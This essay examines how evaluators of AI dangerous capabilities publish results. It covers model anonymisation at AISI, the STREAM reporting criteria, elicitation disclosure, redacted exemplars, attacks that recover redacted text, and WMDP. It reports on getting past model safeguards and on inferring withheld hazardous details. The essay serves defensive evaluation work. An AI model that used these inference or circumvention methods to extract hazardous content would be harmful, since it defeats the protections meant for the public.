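Low totals narrow the possible results for individual models in the same way. In the MLCommons data, 1.56% of the pooled responses to plain requests about violent crime were unsafe. Eight models answered 24 requests each, which gives 192 responses, so three were unsafe. At most three models can have produced them, so at least five gave none, although MLCommons did not publish any model's result for that category. Rounding the percentage would have made this harder to work out, but it would also have made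 the figures harder to recalculate.

### Unnamed models at the UK AI Security Institute

Another way to protect a detailed table is to remove the names of the models. In May 2024 the UK institute, now usually called AISI, published its first technical results on five publicly available models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It reported in some detail how each model did on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions in four topic areas, and how often most of the models complied with harmful requests. The Green model complied with up to 28% of AISI's private harmful questions when testers made no attempt to get around its safeguards. AISI gave each developer the detailed findings for its own model.

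This format let outsiders compare the models with human experts and criticize the methods, but outsiders could not repeat a test on the same model. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that they also did not know whether AISI had tested the latest versions. A hospital or school using the Green model could not find out that it was the poorly guarded one.

Colour names also hide a model's identity less well than they seem to. AISI used the same colour for each model throughout, so a reader could combine its results into a profile. Part of that profile came from public tests, including 95 published hacking exercises for students. Anyone could have run those exercises on the leading models of the time and looked for a match. A model's scores on public tests can be distinctive enough to identify it, although differences in tools and settings would have made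 a match uncertain.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave coarser results. It drew on tests of more than 30 systems but mostly charted the best score any model had reached by a given date. AISI wrote that it did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". It also withheld details of high-risk tasks, and one chart named neither the tasks nor the models.

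Readers can still calculate some absolute scores from these charts. AISI gives scores relative to human experts, who got 38% on its biology questions. It reports that the best models exceed the experts by up to 60%, so the top score is about 61%. The report also compares the safeguards of two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a way around the first system's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for the second's. Withholding the names gave the first system limited protection, since someone with similar skill could have tried every leading system in an afternoon.

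AISI has not moved steadily towards either naming models or withholding their names. Its index of posts lists evaluations of named models from late 2024, including OpenAI's o1, and several from 2026, including reports on the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. The GPT-5.5 report called it one of the strongest models AISI had tested on cyber tasks, so AISI sometimes names models even when the results are not reassuring. However, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute kept a lot of its research private.

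### What silence reveals

Evaluators may prefer to decide what to publish after they see the results, because the same table can be harmless for one model and dangerous for another. But readers can learn the policy and use it to infer what was withheld. If the cake developer publishes every rescue score below 30 and withholds the rest, readers can infer from a blank cell that the model scored 30 or higher.

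Withholding a few results for other reasons does little to hide which ones are alarming. Suppose 10 of 100 test results are alarming and an evaluator withholds all of them, along with 5 reassuring results that a contract keeps confidential. A reader can then infer that each missing result has a 10 in 15 chance, or 67%, of being alarming. If the evaluator instead withheld a random half of the 90 reassuring results, the chance would fall to 10 in 55, or 18%, but readers would lose 45 reassuring results.

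Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, readers can infer something about the results from what evaluators withhold. The Forum's brief says evaluators should name the model they tested if the results would not significantly help an attacker, or if the model is already public. If an evaluator following the brief omits the name, a reader can conclude that the model is unreleased and the results were worrying. Evaluators may also withhold the specific field of biology if the results call for it. If a developer reported on "virology" last year and only on "biology" this year, the change may reveal that the newer results were more sensitive. The brief does not discuss what readers could infer from such changes.

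The MLCommons policy largely avoids the problem because it applies to whole categories. MLCommons withholds weapons results for all eight models, so their absence reveals nothing about any particular model. The published results could still be selective if companies were able to withdraw a model after a bad result. In this round, they could decline publication only where a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

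### Whether claims of inability need more disclosure

According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts think evaluators should disclose more when they claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. Developers can use such a claim in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. If the claim is wrong, the developer may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, so outsiders have good reason to examine the claim. The evaluator has also looked for the dangerous ability and not found it, which suggests the results contain less for an attacker to use. For model A, the cake developer might publish all three topic scores, the number of attempts and the hours spent on elicitation.

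The second argument holds for the model's results but not for the rest of the file. A question that this year's model gets wrong still indicates a hard step, and its answer key is as useful to an attacker as if the model had succeeded. Even a low score in one topic can reveal the bottleneck. A rule requiring full disclosure for every claim of inability could force an evaluator to publish such material. The Forum allows exceptions because even a high-level finding may be too sensitive to release if it confirms a new biological threat or an exploitable weakness.

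A narrower rule could require more detail about scores and methods while exempting the questions and answers. Readers could still infer danger from a short report if reassuring reports included a full breakdown and alarming ones gave only a risk level. That matters little if the evaluator always publishes the risk level, because readers already know the conclusion and learn almost nothing more from the missing detail. An evaluator who also withholds the risk level for dangerous models has to withhold both for some safe models, or readers will guess it.

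## Describing test methods in general terms

Readers also need to know how an evaluator got its scores, and the evaluator can describe the method without publishing the questions. A more detailed description lets readers find more faults in the test, but it also gives an attacker more to copy.

### One test at four levels of detail

Suppose the cake developer drafts four descriptions of its test, each more detailed than the last.

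A description of the *purpose* alone might read: "We tested whether our model could help an amateur copy the guild's caramel cake. We concluded that it could not." Readers cannot perform any of the four checks, because they have no figures to recalculate and no method to judge. An attacker learns only that the developer thinks an AI model might help someone copy the cake, which is a small attention hazard.

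An *outline* adds the structure of the test: "The model answered 120 short-answer questions, with 40 each on ingredients, oven work and rescuing a collapsing caramel layer. Our pastry chefs wrote the questions, and another AI model graded the answers. The model got 78 right, including 12 rescue questions. Our threshold was 30." Readers can recalculate the 65% and see how far the model was from the threshold. They can also begin the validity check by asking whether written answers measure kitchen skill well. However, an attacker can learn from the outline that the caramel is the hard part.

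To describe the *procedure*, the developer explains how it carried out each step: "Each rescue question describes a failure from one of our chefs' own kitchens. A second chef answered the question without seeing the answer key, and we dropped the question if the two chefs disagreed. The model's answer earned a point if its first suggestion matched the key in meaning. Two chefs regraded 60 answers and agreed with the grading model on 57. The tested model could search a library of cookbooks, and we also tested a version trained on pastry manuals. Two people spent 80 hours improving the prompts."

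Readers can now do most of the validity check. They know that the rescue questions did not come from a beginners' cookbook, and they may object that the grading ignores a correct second suggestion. Other bakers could write new questions in the same way and try to replicate the result, but they could not rerun the original test. The attacker learns that cookbooks and pastry manuals might be worth trying, but not which ones helped or what the prompts were.

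The *full instructions* contain every question, the answer key, the exact prompts, the training data and the settings. One entry might read: "Question 87. The caramel sinks after ten minutes. What should the baker change first? Key: Chill the batter before pouring. Prompt: You are a pastry chef with thirty years' experience. Name the most likely cause, then the remedy. Limit: 300 words." Anyone with access to the same model can rerun the test, but an attacker also gets 120 problems with expert solutions and an already refined prompt.

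No level of detail provides an integrity check. The developer could have edited even the full instructions after seeing the results, and readers couldn't tell unless someone outside the developer held an earlier copy.

Readers gain a great deal when a developer publishes a procedure rather than an outline, but the hazard rises most sharply when the developer goes on to publish the full instructions. A sensible default is therefore to publish the procedure and examine its riskiest sentences one by one.

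### The 28 criteria of STREAM

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, calls for roughly this level of detail from evaluators who use chemical and biological benchmarks. It grew out of a checklist that co-author Luca Righetti wrote in 2024 to analyse developers' reports on weapons-related tests. The three lead authors expanded the checklist separately, merged their drafts and sought comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They changed or removed criteria that reviewers flagged as too sensitive. Five people then used a near-final draft to score two recent model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response.

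The result is 28 criteria in six groups. Most of them require nothing that would help an attacker.

| Group | Criteria | Usually safe to publish | May need redaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would count as evidence for or against the ability | Threat model; example item |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of items; answer format; who wrote the key; who or what graded the answers; agreement between graders | Grading instructions, for human graders and for grading models |
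| Elicitation | 3 | Model version | Attempts to get around safeguards; prompts, tools and fine-tuning |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores; uncertainty; number of runs | Comparison of different test setups |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were; their scores, time limits and pay; reasons for having no human baseline | Usually nothing |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | Conclusion; what would have changed it; forecasts; time to consider the results before release | Details of disagreements among evaluators |

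On this sorting, evaluators can usually meet 20 of the 28 criteria without publishing anything hazardous, and they can often partly meet the other eight. For the threat model, for instance, they have to name the type of attacker, the type of weapon and the AI abilities that would help. This is much less detailed than the "fully specified" threat models that the Frontier Model Forum reserves for trusted networks. Evaluators may also publish example items with the sensitive parts blacked out.

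Reviewers score each criterion at 0, 0.5 or 1. A developer gets half a point for including everything on a list of minimum details, and a full point for also including all or most of a longer list. For example, under the uncertainty criterion, the cake developer gets no points for reporting "65%, with a confidence interval of 56% to 73%", because the minimum includes the confidence level. Specifying that this is a 95% interval earns half a point, and also giving the number of runs earns the full point.

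Reviewers score each test in a report separately, except on the interpretation criteria, which can apply once to the whole report. No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. The criteria for graders don't apply to a multiple-choice test, and a test with a human baseline doesn't need to explain why it lacks one. That leaves 20 criteria for a multiple-choice test with a human baseline and 23 for an open-ended one. All the information has to be in the report itself, so a developer that uses a published benchmark but omits the expert scores gets no credit for them, even though readers could find them in the original paper.

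In McCaslin and colleagues' view, a report that loses points on any criterion does not give outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny. But the points measure only the reporting. A developer could take its rescue questions from a beginners' cookbook, describe this honestly and still get full marks, though readers would then have the information they need to reject the test.

STREAM also covers part of the integrity check, which the Forum's tiers omit. For full marks, evaluators must state whether they chose their thresholds before or after the test, and whether they registered in advance which results would have led them to a higher risk rating. They can register this publicly or with a credible third party.

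One harmless sentence about method can save readers a lot of guesswork. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) explains that the company calculates its 95% confidence intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each question. It warns that these intervals can be too narrow because they leave out much of the variation between questions. SecureBio's ± 0.3% came without such an explanation.

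### Details that only a third party sees

Under STREAM, a developer can still get credit for a detail that is too sensitive to publish. To do so, the developer gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute. The developer then confirms in the public report that it shared that specific detail, and includes a statement about it from the independent party.

Readers thus get a reviewer's statement instead of the evidence, so the statement's value depends on what the reviewer did. Suppose the cake developer withholds its prompts. A baking institute could write, "We received the developer's prompts on 3 May." Or it could write, "Two of our chefs spent four days on the developer's prompts, then wrote their own and got 13 rescue questions right instead of 12. We doubt that better prompts would have reached the threshold of 30." The second statement gives readers the institute's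 judgment on whether better prompts would have changed the conclusion, and the work behind that judgment, without revealing any prompt.

When the missing details concern elicitation, McCaslin and colleagues want the independent party to vouch for how rigorous the work was. They do not set a minimum for the party's time or access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that both are often limited in practice. They note that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an evaluation organization, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An outside reviewer's statement should therefore mention how long the reviewer had and what the developer withheld.

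Sharing the details privately has risks too. A reviewer could leak a method for getting around safeguards, or carry one company's know-how to another while working for both. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries use, including confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and logs of who opened which file.

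Evaluators can also tell readers how much a redaction matters. When SecureBio redacts part of a report, it indicates whether the missing material significantly affects its conclusions, though readers still have to trust its judgment. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information before publication, but it does not let them remove results to hide poor performance.

### The dispute over elicitation

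Elicitation is the hardest part of a method to describe safely because readers and attackers want the same details. To meet STREAM's minimum, evaluators report how they prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and whether they used tools, fine-tuning or scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task in steps). For full marks, they also describe how they developed the prompts, with examples if possible, and give the time or length limits, the sampling settings, and the data or methods used for fine-tuning.

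The case for publishing these details is that a half-hearted attempt to draw out a model's capabilities makes it look safe. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which found that single techniques, such as training a model to use tools or prompting it to reason step by step, can raise its benchmark scores to the level of much larger models. A developer that wants to release a model also has little reason to keep looking for such gains, since each one makes the model look more dangerous.

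The Frontier Model Forum worries that publishing elicitation methods would draw malicious actors' attention to potentially dangerous capabilities and help them misuse models. The methods can also be commercially valuable.

The two sides may disagree less in practice than in principle, because much of elicitation is routine. An attacker gains nothing from learning that evaluators asked a model to reason step by step. The sensitive parts are specific details, such as a prompt that got past the model's refusals, a set of fine-tuning data, or the finding that one technique greatly improved the answers on one dangerous topic. The risk also depends on who can use the method. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, while the developer of a closed model can refuse to train it on dangerous material. But an attacker could try a fine-tuning method developed for a closed model on an open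 one.

The Frontier Model Forum suggested publishing only hours and general principles as a compromise. The sample text in STREAM shows what this could look like, using invented figures. Six researchers work on elicitation for eight weeks, outside specialists spend another 120 hours on adversarial prompts, and the model can search scientific databases and use basic chemistry calculators. These details show readers that the effort was serious without giving attackers a prompt to copy.

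Hours are a weak measure of quality, though. Suppose the cake developer spends 200 hours refining its prompts but never notices that a length limit cuts off the model's answers before they reach the remedy. The model gets 12 rescue questions right, and the report looks thorough because of the hours listed. Someone who spent two hours reading the answers would have found the fault. The developer could usefully add how many answers the evaluators read and what share of the failures they traced to the setup, since neither figure would help an attacker.

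Evaluators can also show how the score changed as they tried harder to draw out the model's abilities. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model scores 47.3% in the standard setup and 52.6% with additional scaffolding. It scores 63.7% when the evaluators also raise the limits on time and length and keep the best of five answers. The score is still rising, so a reader should not treat 63.7% as the model's limit. If the last few techniques had added nothing, the reader could be more confident that the score was near the limit, although the evaluators might just have run out of good ideas. A table of these scores is more informative than a count of hours, and it adds only a small risk because labels such as "additional scaffolding" reveal little about the methods.

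Vague labels can also mislead. If "best of five" means that the evaluators used the answer key to choose the best answer, the score overstates what an attacker would get, because an attacker has no key. The evaluators should therefore explain who or what chose the answer.

Developers have published much less than the compromise would allow. OpenAI wrote that it tried custom training, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant" in its o3 tests, and that the results were a lower bound on what the model could do. For the biology tests, it did not give the hours or explain which methods it used on which test. The warning about a lower bound is correct, but to judge whether the model is safely below a threshold, readers also need some idea of how far its true ability might be above the score. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*,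 found no full account of elicitation in the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suggest publishing as much as possible and having a third party check the rest.

### The modified protocol test in the o3 report

A general description can be accurate and still hide a flaw. In their paper on STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues use ProtocolQA, one of the biology tests in the o3 report, to illustrate why developers should document their changes to a published benchmark. The research organization FutureHouse created ProtocolQA as a multiple-choice test. Each question introduces a serious error into a common published laboratory protocol, describes the result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI removed the answer options, so the model had to write its own short answer.

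OpenAI documented this change fairly well. It said it had modified 108 questions to make the test "harder and more realistic". As a baseline, it recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, and reported their median score of 42% and consensus score of 54%. It also warned that the model might have benefited from online discussions of the original benchmark. That warning matters because the only version of o3 to reach the median expert's score could browse the web. Reed and colleagues conclude that OpenAI flagged the change "very clearly".

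The description of the test does not cover the grading. A computer can mark a multiple-choice test, but a person or a model has to judge whether a written answer is right. OpenAI did not state which it used, what the rubric was or how often graders agreed. If a strict grader rejected one in five correct answers because of their wording, a model that solved 50% of the problems would score 40%, just below the median expert. The comparison would still be fair if the grader was equally strict with the experts, but readers have no information about that either.

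Secrecy probably doesn't explain the gap, since the questions came from a published dataset about ordinary laboratory work. For a more sensitive test in the same report, on the stages of creating a biological threat, OpenAI named the grading model and said it had checked the model's grades against a biosecurity expert's. OpenAI still used the open-ended protocol test in its 2026 *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card. In April 2026, it also added new material to the web version of the o3 report but left the description of this test unchanged.

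The missing information may even have raised the report's mark. Reed and colleagues found that the description at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. But 23 criteria should apply to an open-ended test with a human baseline, so they seem to have left out the three on grading, perhaps because they couldn't tell which set of grading criteria applied. If they had counted those three as unmet, the share would have fallen from 55% to 48%. Reviewers could prevent this by counting all three as unmet when the grader is unnamed.

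The virology test in the same report is a better example of a hidden flaw. OpenAI described it as "single select multiple choice", meaning the model picks one correct answer. On this version o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, so a reader would conclude that the newer model was no better at troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct option. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

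Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling, so that it could no longer separate the two models. Chance may also have contributed, since a tie at 59% on 350 questions is compatible with a real difference of up to about seven points if the two scores are independent. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report, but it could have explained how the choice of format might affect the comparison. The four words it published were of no use to an attacker. Most readers would have missed their significance, but specialists could tell from them which format to compare with the harder one.

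## Redacted and sanitized example tasks

Outsiders may struggle to picture a test's questions even after reading a good description of the test, so an evaluator can publish an exemplar, a single item that shows what the rest of the test is like. Exemplars mainly help with the validity check, because a specialist who reads one question and its answer can begin to judge whether the test covers real difficulties or textbook facts. Items and answer keys can be hazardous, so evaluators have to alter the exemplar or choose it carefully.

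### Four kinds of exemplar

Suppose one of the cake developer's 40 rescue questions reads: "An amateur bakes the cake in a glass dish. After twenty minutes the caramel leaks through the sponge. What went wrong, and what should the baker change?" The answer key reads: "Glass heats slowly, so the sponge has not set when the caramel melts. Use a metal tin." The guild wants to keep the metal tin secret.

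The developer could *blank out words*. The question would begin, "An amateur bakes the cake in a [type of dish]", and the key would read, "[Material] heats slowly, so the sponge has not set when the caramel melts. Use a [different dish]." Readers can see that the question asks for a diagnosis and a remedy and concerns the step that stops amateurs, but they can't check the key and can only guess how hard the question is.

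*Substituting a harmless subject* changes the topic but keeps the structure: "A cook bakes a cherry pie in a glass dish. After twenty minutes the filling leaks through the bottom crust. What went wrong, and what should the cook change?" Readers can now check the whole answer, but that answer is still a metal tin, and a copyist who reads it may try one for the cake. To protect the secret, the developer also has to change the remedy, perhaps by making the filling too wet and the answer "Add starch." That version is safe, but it may be much easier than the original because so many cookbooks cover runny pies.

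The developer could instead *write a new item of equal difficulty*, without copying the original's structure: "A baker's macarons crack on top, although the oven temperature is right. What should the baker do differently?" The key is "Let the shells dry before baking." To show that the two questions are equally hard, the developer gives both to 20 pastry students, and nine get each one right. Readers can try the new question themselves and compare their result with the students' 45%. With only 20 students, though, the 95% interval around each 45% runs from about 23% to 67%, so the match is loose. Readers also have to take the developer's word that macarons have anything to do with the cake. (Evaluators sometimes build an entire test from safer questions, but here the new item only illustrates a hidden one.)

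Finally, the developer could *publish a real item that happens to be harmless*, such as this one about ingredients: "The baker has only salted butter. What else in the recipe should change?" The correct answer is "Leave out the added salt." The question is real and complete, but it is harmless because it is far from the hard step. Suppose 30 of the 120 questions are safe to print and the model got 27 of them right, or 90%. It then got 51 of the other 90 right, or 57%. Any example from the safe 30 would probably make the test look easier than it is.

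| Exemplar | What readers learn about difficulty | What readers learn about relevance | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real item with blanks | A rough idea | A lot, if the topic stays visible | Readers fill in the blanks |
| Harmless subject | Little, unless the new subject is equally obscure | The type of reasoning | The same reasoning reveals the secret |
| New item of equal difficulty | A lot, if the evaluator publishes the comparison | Very little | Readers assume a relevance they cannot check |
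| Real harmless item | The difficulty of that item only | Often a misleading impression | Readers misjudge the rest of the test |

A developer can avoid some of these weaknesses by publishing both a redacted real task to show relevance and a new task to show difficulty.

### How typical the example is

STREAM (McCaslin et al.) requires at least one item with a sample answer for each test. Evaluators may redact major parts of this example if the rest still illustrates how complex the task is. For full marks, they must also state whether the example is representative in difficulty and in relevance to the threat, and explain any way it is not.

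Their model example is an invented biology question that asks for a long laboratory procedure in four parts. Brackets hide the pathogen and other key details. In the sample answer, one bracket replaces four steps of about 600 words and another replaces three containment procedures of about 450 words. According to a note, the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty, and its level of technical detail is typical of the test.

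Readers learn from this that a good answer runs to more than 1,000 words, unlike an answer to a multiple-choice question. They also learn that the question is slightly harder than average for the test, which on a 120-item test would mean harder than about 65 of the items.

But a percentile only ranks the question against others on the same test, and an average question on an easy test is easy. The evaluator could add an absolute figure, such as the share of experts who answered correctly. The percentile also depends on which questions the evaluator ranks. The glass-dish question might be at the 60th percentile of the whole cake test and still be one of the easier rescue questions. The note in the model example covers relevance less well than difficulty, since two questions can require equal technical detail when only one concerns the bottleneck.

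Evaluators who pick the example after seeing the results can also mislead without lying. If the model did badly, an easy-looking example makes the low score more reassuring. An outside reviewer could prevent this by drawing an item at random before anyone redacts it. Publishing three items, from near the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, would also show how much the questions vary.

Each published example reveals a larger share of a short test. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 100 people attempted five research tasks, half of them with help from GPT-4. OpenAI withheld the task list and the rubrics, and covered parts of a sample model response with grey bars. But it published the wording of one task, with one sample criterion for each of the three scores that experts assigned. That task was a fifth of the test, whereas one question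 from the cake test is less than 1%. OpenAI also explained that participants who missed a basic step got no accuracy points for later steps that depended on it. This rule helps readers interpret the scores without revealing anything about the answers.

### SecureBio's labelled brackets

The text that replaces a redacted passage can matter as much as what the evaluator removes. In its GPT-5.5 report, SecureBio illustrated the model's partial refusals by quoting a response to a task about choosing protein design software, with the sensitive parts replaced by bracketed descriptions. The model refused to recommend a tool for a "[dual-use objective]", then listed "[several examples of correct answers]" as generally relevant and described "[one correct answer]" as commonly suitable for harmless projects.

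Plain black bars would have shown readers only a refusal followed by some hidden names. The labels show that the hidden names were correct answers, which is the point of the quotation. Readers still have to trust SecureBio's grading, but the labels make clear which judgments they are relying on.

Labels also help anyone trying to undo the redaction, since they show what kind of thing is missing. An appendix to the same report describes the nine tasks in this evaluation and names software used in some of them, so a specialist could probably guess some of the hidden tools. That probably does little harm, because such tools are widely known and SecureBio kept the objective hidden.

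### Deciding what to redact

Evaluators need a rule for which words to remove, or they may redact whatever makes them nervous. SecureBio decides whether material is an information hazard by checking whether it falls in the refusal set of the BioTIER benchmark, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or by doing both.

BioTIER is SecureBio's test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. Its 542 prompts fall into three sets (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026).

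| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow group of the highest-risk topics | Nobody, except vetted people testing safeguards |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Legitimate research with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including 60 prompts close to the boundary | Everyone |

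The first two sets form the 398-prompt refusal set. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote all the prompts by hand. Each prompt then went through three rounds of expert review, and the reviewers had to agree before it entered the benchmark. They also wrote more prompts to cover topics the collection had missed.

An evaluator could check whether each passage in a draft report would help answer a prompt in the refusal set. The 60 harmless prompts near the boundary show what the evaluator can safely leave in. The division between the first two sets could also help the evaluator decide who can see a passage, since one that is unsuitable for the public may be suitable for verified researchers.

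Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that experts' judgments about risk thresholds are subjective and that the sets will need regular review. BioTIER covers only biology so far. A list of dangerous questions is also not well suited to catching facts that are harmless separately but sensitive together. For example, "Glass heats slowly" is in any cookbook, and it becomes sensitive only next to a sentence about leaking caramel.

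Some attention hazards also can't be identified from the prompts alone, because the sensitive fact may be which theme models guard poorly. Marshall and colleagues found that a single theme accounted for a large share of the dangerous prompts that even the most cautious models answered. They publish descriptions of all the themes but identify the one behind this result only by a code "for safety".

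Most people cannot check a redaction against the full set of BioTIER prompts, because SecureBio does not publish it. Marshall and colleagues offer the data on reasonable request to organizations with a track record in AI safety research. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a gated request process for AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers. These groups could tell whether SecureBio applied its rule consistently, but other readers have only the theme descriptions and a few samples.

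The samples are good examples, though. The paper prints nine prompts, three from each set, without answers. Each is rated low, medium or high for detail, creativity and the skill it implies, and labeled by how practical or conceptual it is. The paper also charts these ratings and labels for the refusal set and the harmless set, so readers can see where a sample falls, which is more informative than a single percentile. Six of the nine come from the refusal set, so SecureBio presumably considers some dangerous questions safe to print without their answers.

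### Removing too little and too much

Redaction can fail to hide the secret while also removing information that readers need. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measured both failures in *RedacBench*, using 514 texts, mostly company and government emails. They extracted 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from the texts, and used 187 confidentiality policies to mark which were sensitive. Language models then redacted the texts, and another model judged which statements a reader could still infer.

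Blanking out sensitive words and phrases removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive statements, depending on the model, and kept 73% to 85% of the harmless ones. Rewriting the text removed more. GPT-5-mini removed the most sensitive statements, 81%, by rewriting each text twice, but it kept only 38% of the harmless ones. Its second rewrite removed a further 17.5% of the sensitive statements and 19.6% of the harmless ones, so it did slightly more harm than good if keeping a harmless statement matters as much as removing a sensitive one.

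Deleting half the statements at random would remove about 50% of the sensitive ones and keep about 50% of the rest. The two percentages would add up to about 100 whatever share was deleted. Across the eleven models and three methods that Jeon and colleagues tested, the sum ranged from 116 to 128, so the models could tell sensitive material from harmless material, but not very well. A specialist redacting one test question should do better than a language model working through office email, although specialists also have to deal with secrets that readers can infer from the surrounding text.

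An overly cautious developer might print the cake question as "An amateur bakes [redacted] in [redacted]. After [redacted], [redacted]. What went wrong?" Readers learn little from this except that the question exists. Before publishing, the developer could show the redacted version to one group of pastry chefs and the full version to another, and ask both groups to rate the question's difficulty and relevance. The redacted example is useless if the first group's ratings are no better than guesses.

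### Recovering the missing words

A baker who reads "[material] heats slowly" will probably think of glass. Researchers have measured how often software can fill in such blanks, mainly to test whether redaction protects people's privacy. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, built a program that searches a collection of documents for passages related to a blank and has a language model fill it in. The program fills the blanks one at a time, using its earlier guesses as context. The table shows how often one of their models recovered the exact wording.

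| Documents the program could search | Biographies | Court rulings | Synthetic medical notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6% | 1% | 18% |
| Background documents | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| Background and related originals, but not the original of the redacted text | 10% | 14% | 42% |
| All of these and the original of the redacted text | 80% | 66% | 91% |

The program did well mainly when it could find the original text. This suggests that if a question writer adapts a hazardous-capability question from a published paper, an attacker may be able to find the paper and fill in the blanks. A question based on an expert's unpublished experience should be safer to print with blanks, because there is no original to find.

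However, exact matches understate the leak. On the court rulings, a larger model with background documents recovered the exact wording only 11% of the time, but almost half the words in its guesses appeared in the original. A close guess can be enough for an attacker, just as a copyist who guesses "Pyrex bowl" instead of "glass dish" will still use a metal tin.

In a follow-up on court rulings, Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, had a model fill in the blanks in several different orders and combined its guesses. Switching to a version of the model trained to reason step by step raised exact recovery from 49% to 57% when the originals were available, but only from 14.5% to 15.3% when they were not, so better reasoning did little to make up for missing knowledge. The model had only about 4 billion parameters, and current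 frontier models contain far more knowledge, so these figures may be too low for a well-equipped attacker.

None of these experiments used questions from hazardous-capability evaluations. Redacted technical details may be easier to recover than redacted personal details, because a missing name could belong to thousands of people, while only a few methods may fit a missing step. Charpentier and Lison's results are consistent with this, since common categories such as places and numbers were usually easier to recover than unique identifiers.

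Evaluators can test a redaction before they publish it. *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024) proposes having a language model generate many complete versions that fit the visible words, then assessing their number, variety and plausibility. The cake developer could do this with a model and with bakers. If eight out of ten bakers write "glass", the blank hides very little. The developer should also check what the guesses have in common, because "glass", "Pyrex" and "ceramic" count as three answers but all suggest the same remedy.

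The layout of a document can leak information too. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, examined 11 popular PDF redaction tools and found that tiny shifts in character positions gave clues to the hidden text. The clues remained even when the tool had deleted the words under the black box, and the researchers recovered hundreds of real redactions. In the cake question, a bar exactly five letters wide would rule out "ceramic" and "silicone" but not "glass". A bracketed label typed into a fresh document avoids this problem. The word counts in STREAM's model example are much safer than an exact bar, because they are approximate and cover hundreds of words.

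### Fragments that add up

A redaction that is safe on its own may fail once a second report appears. Suppose the cake developer prints the question without the word "glass" but leaves "Use a metal tin" in the answer key. Another evaluator later uses the same test and prints "glass dish" but hides the remedy. Anyone who reads both reports can see that the problem is the glass dish and the remedy is a metal tin.

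The medical notes in Charpentier and Lison's first experiment may show this effect. Most of the 85 invented patients had several notes. When the program could also search the other notes unredacted, exact recovery rose from 19% to 42%. The same change added only two or three percentage points for the biographies and court rulings, where the extra documents were mostly about other people and cases. The medical notes also resembled one another in style and structure, so overlap between notes on the same patient may not explain the whole increase.

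Evaluators can limit the problem when they write the test. OpenAI based each of the five tasks in its 2024 study on a different process and a different biological agent, to reduce the information hazard among participants who worked through all five. Examples from unrelated tasks would likewise be harder for readers to combine.

For tests that already exist, the simplest precaution is to print the same exemplar with the same blanks in every report. Evaluators who share a test would need to agree on the exemplar and keep a record of every fragment any of them has published. They should also leave the exemplar out of later scores, since new models may have trained on it.

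## How WMDP's proxy questions were written and filtered

To redact a dangerous question, an evaluator must first have one. Evaluators can instead build a whole test from proxy questions, which are less hazardous questions whose scores should track knowledge too dangerous to test in public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers often test how much a model helps with harmless procedures, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, because legal limits and information hazards make dangerous procedures hard to test.

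The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) applies this idea to knowledge. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and anyone can download them with their answers. Academics and technical consultants wrote and reviewed the questions, at a cost of over $200,000 (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*).

### From threat models to questions

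Li and colleagues designed WMDP to measure hazardous knowledge and to test unlearning methods, which remove knowledge from a trained model instead of teaching it to refuse. Most of the questions concern knowledge that helps an attacker, because removing defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, would make a model worse for legitimate users.

The writers began with a threat model for each subject. The biology model runs from the idea for an attack, through repeated rounds of designing, building and testing, to release. The chemistry model starts with buying materials and ends with using the weapon. In the cybersecurity model, an attacker studies the target, writes code to exploit a weakness found there, launches the attack and keeps control of the machine. The writers then asked what someone might need to know at each stage.

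The questions cover some stages more than others. The cybersecurity questions concentrate on finding and exploiting weaknesses, which Li and colleagues describe as frequently the hardest part of an attack. In biology, they left out some areas that they thought a public benchmark could not even list, and they limited the material on release. A model could therefore know a lot about the omitted areas without WMDP detecting it.

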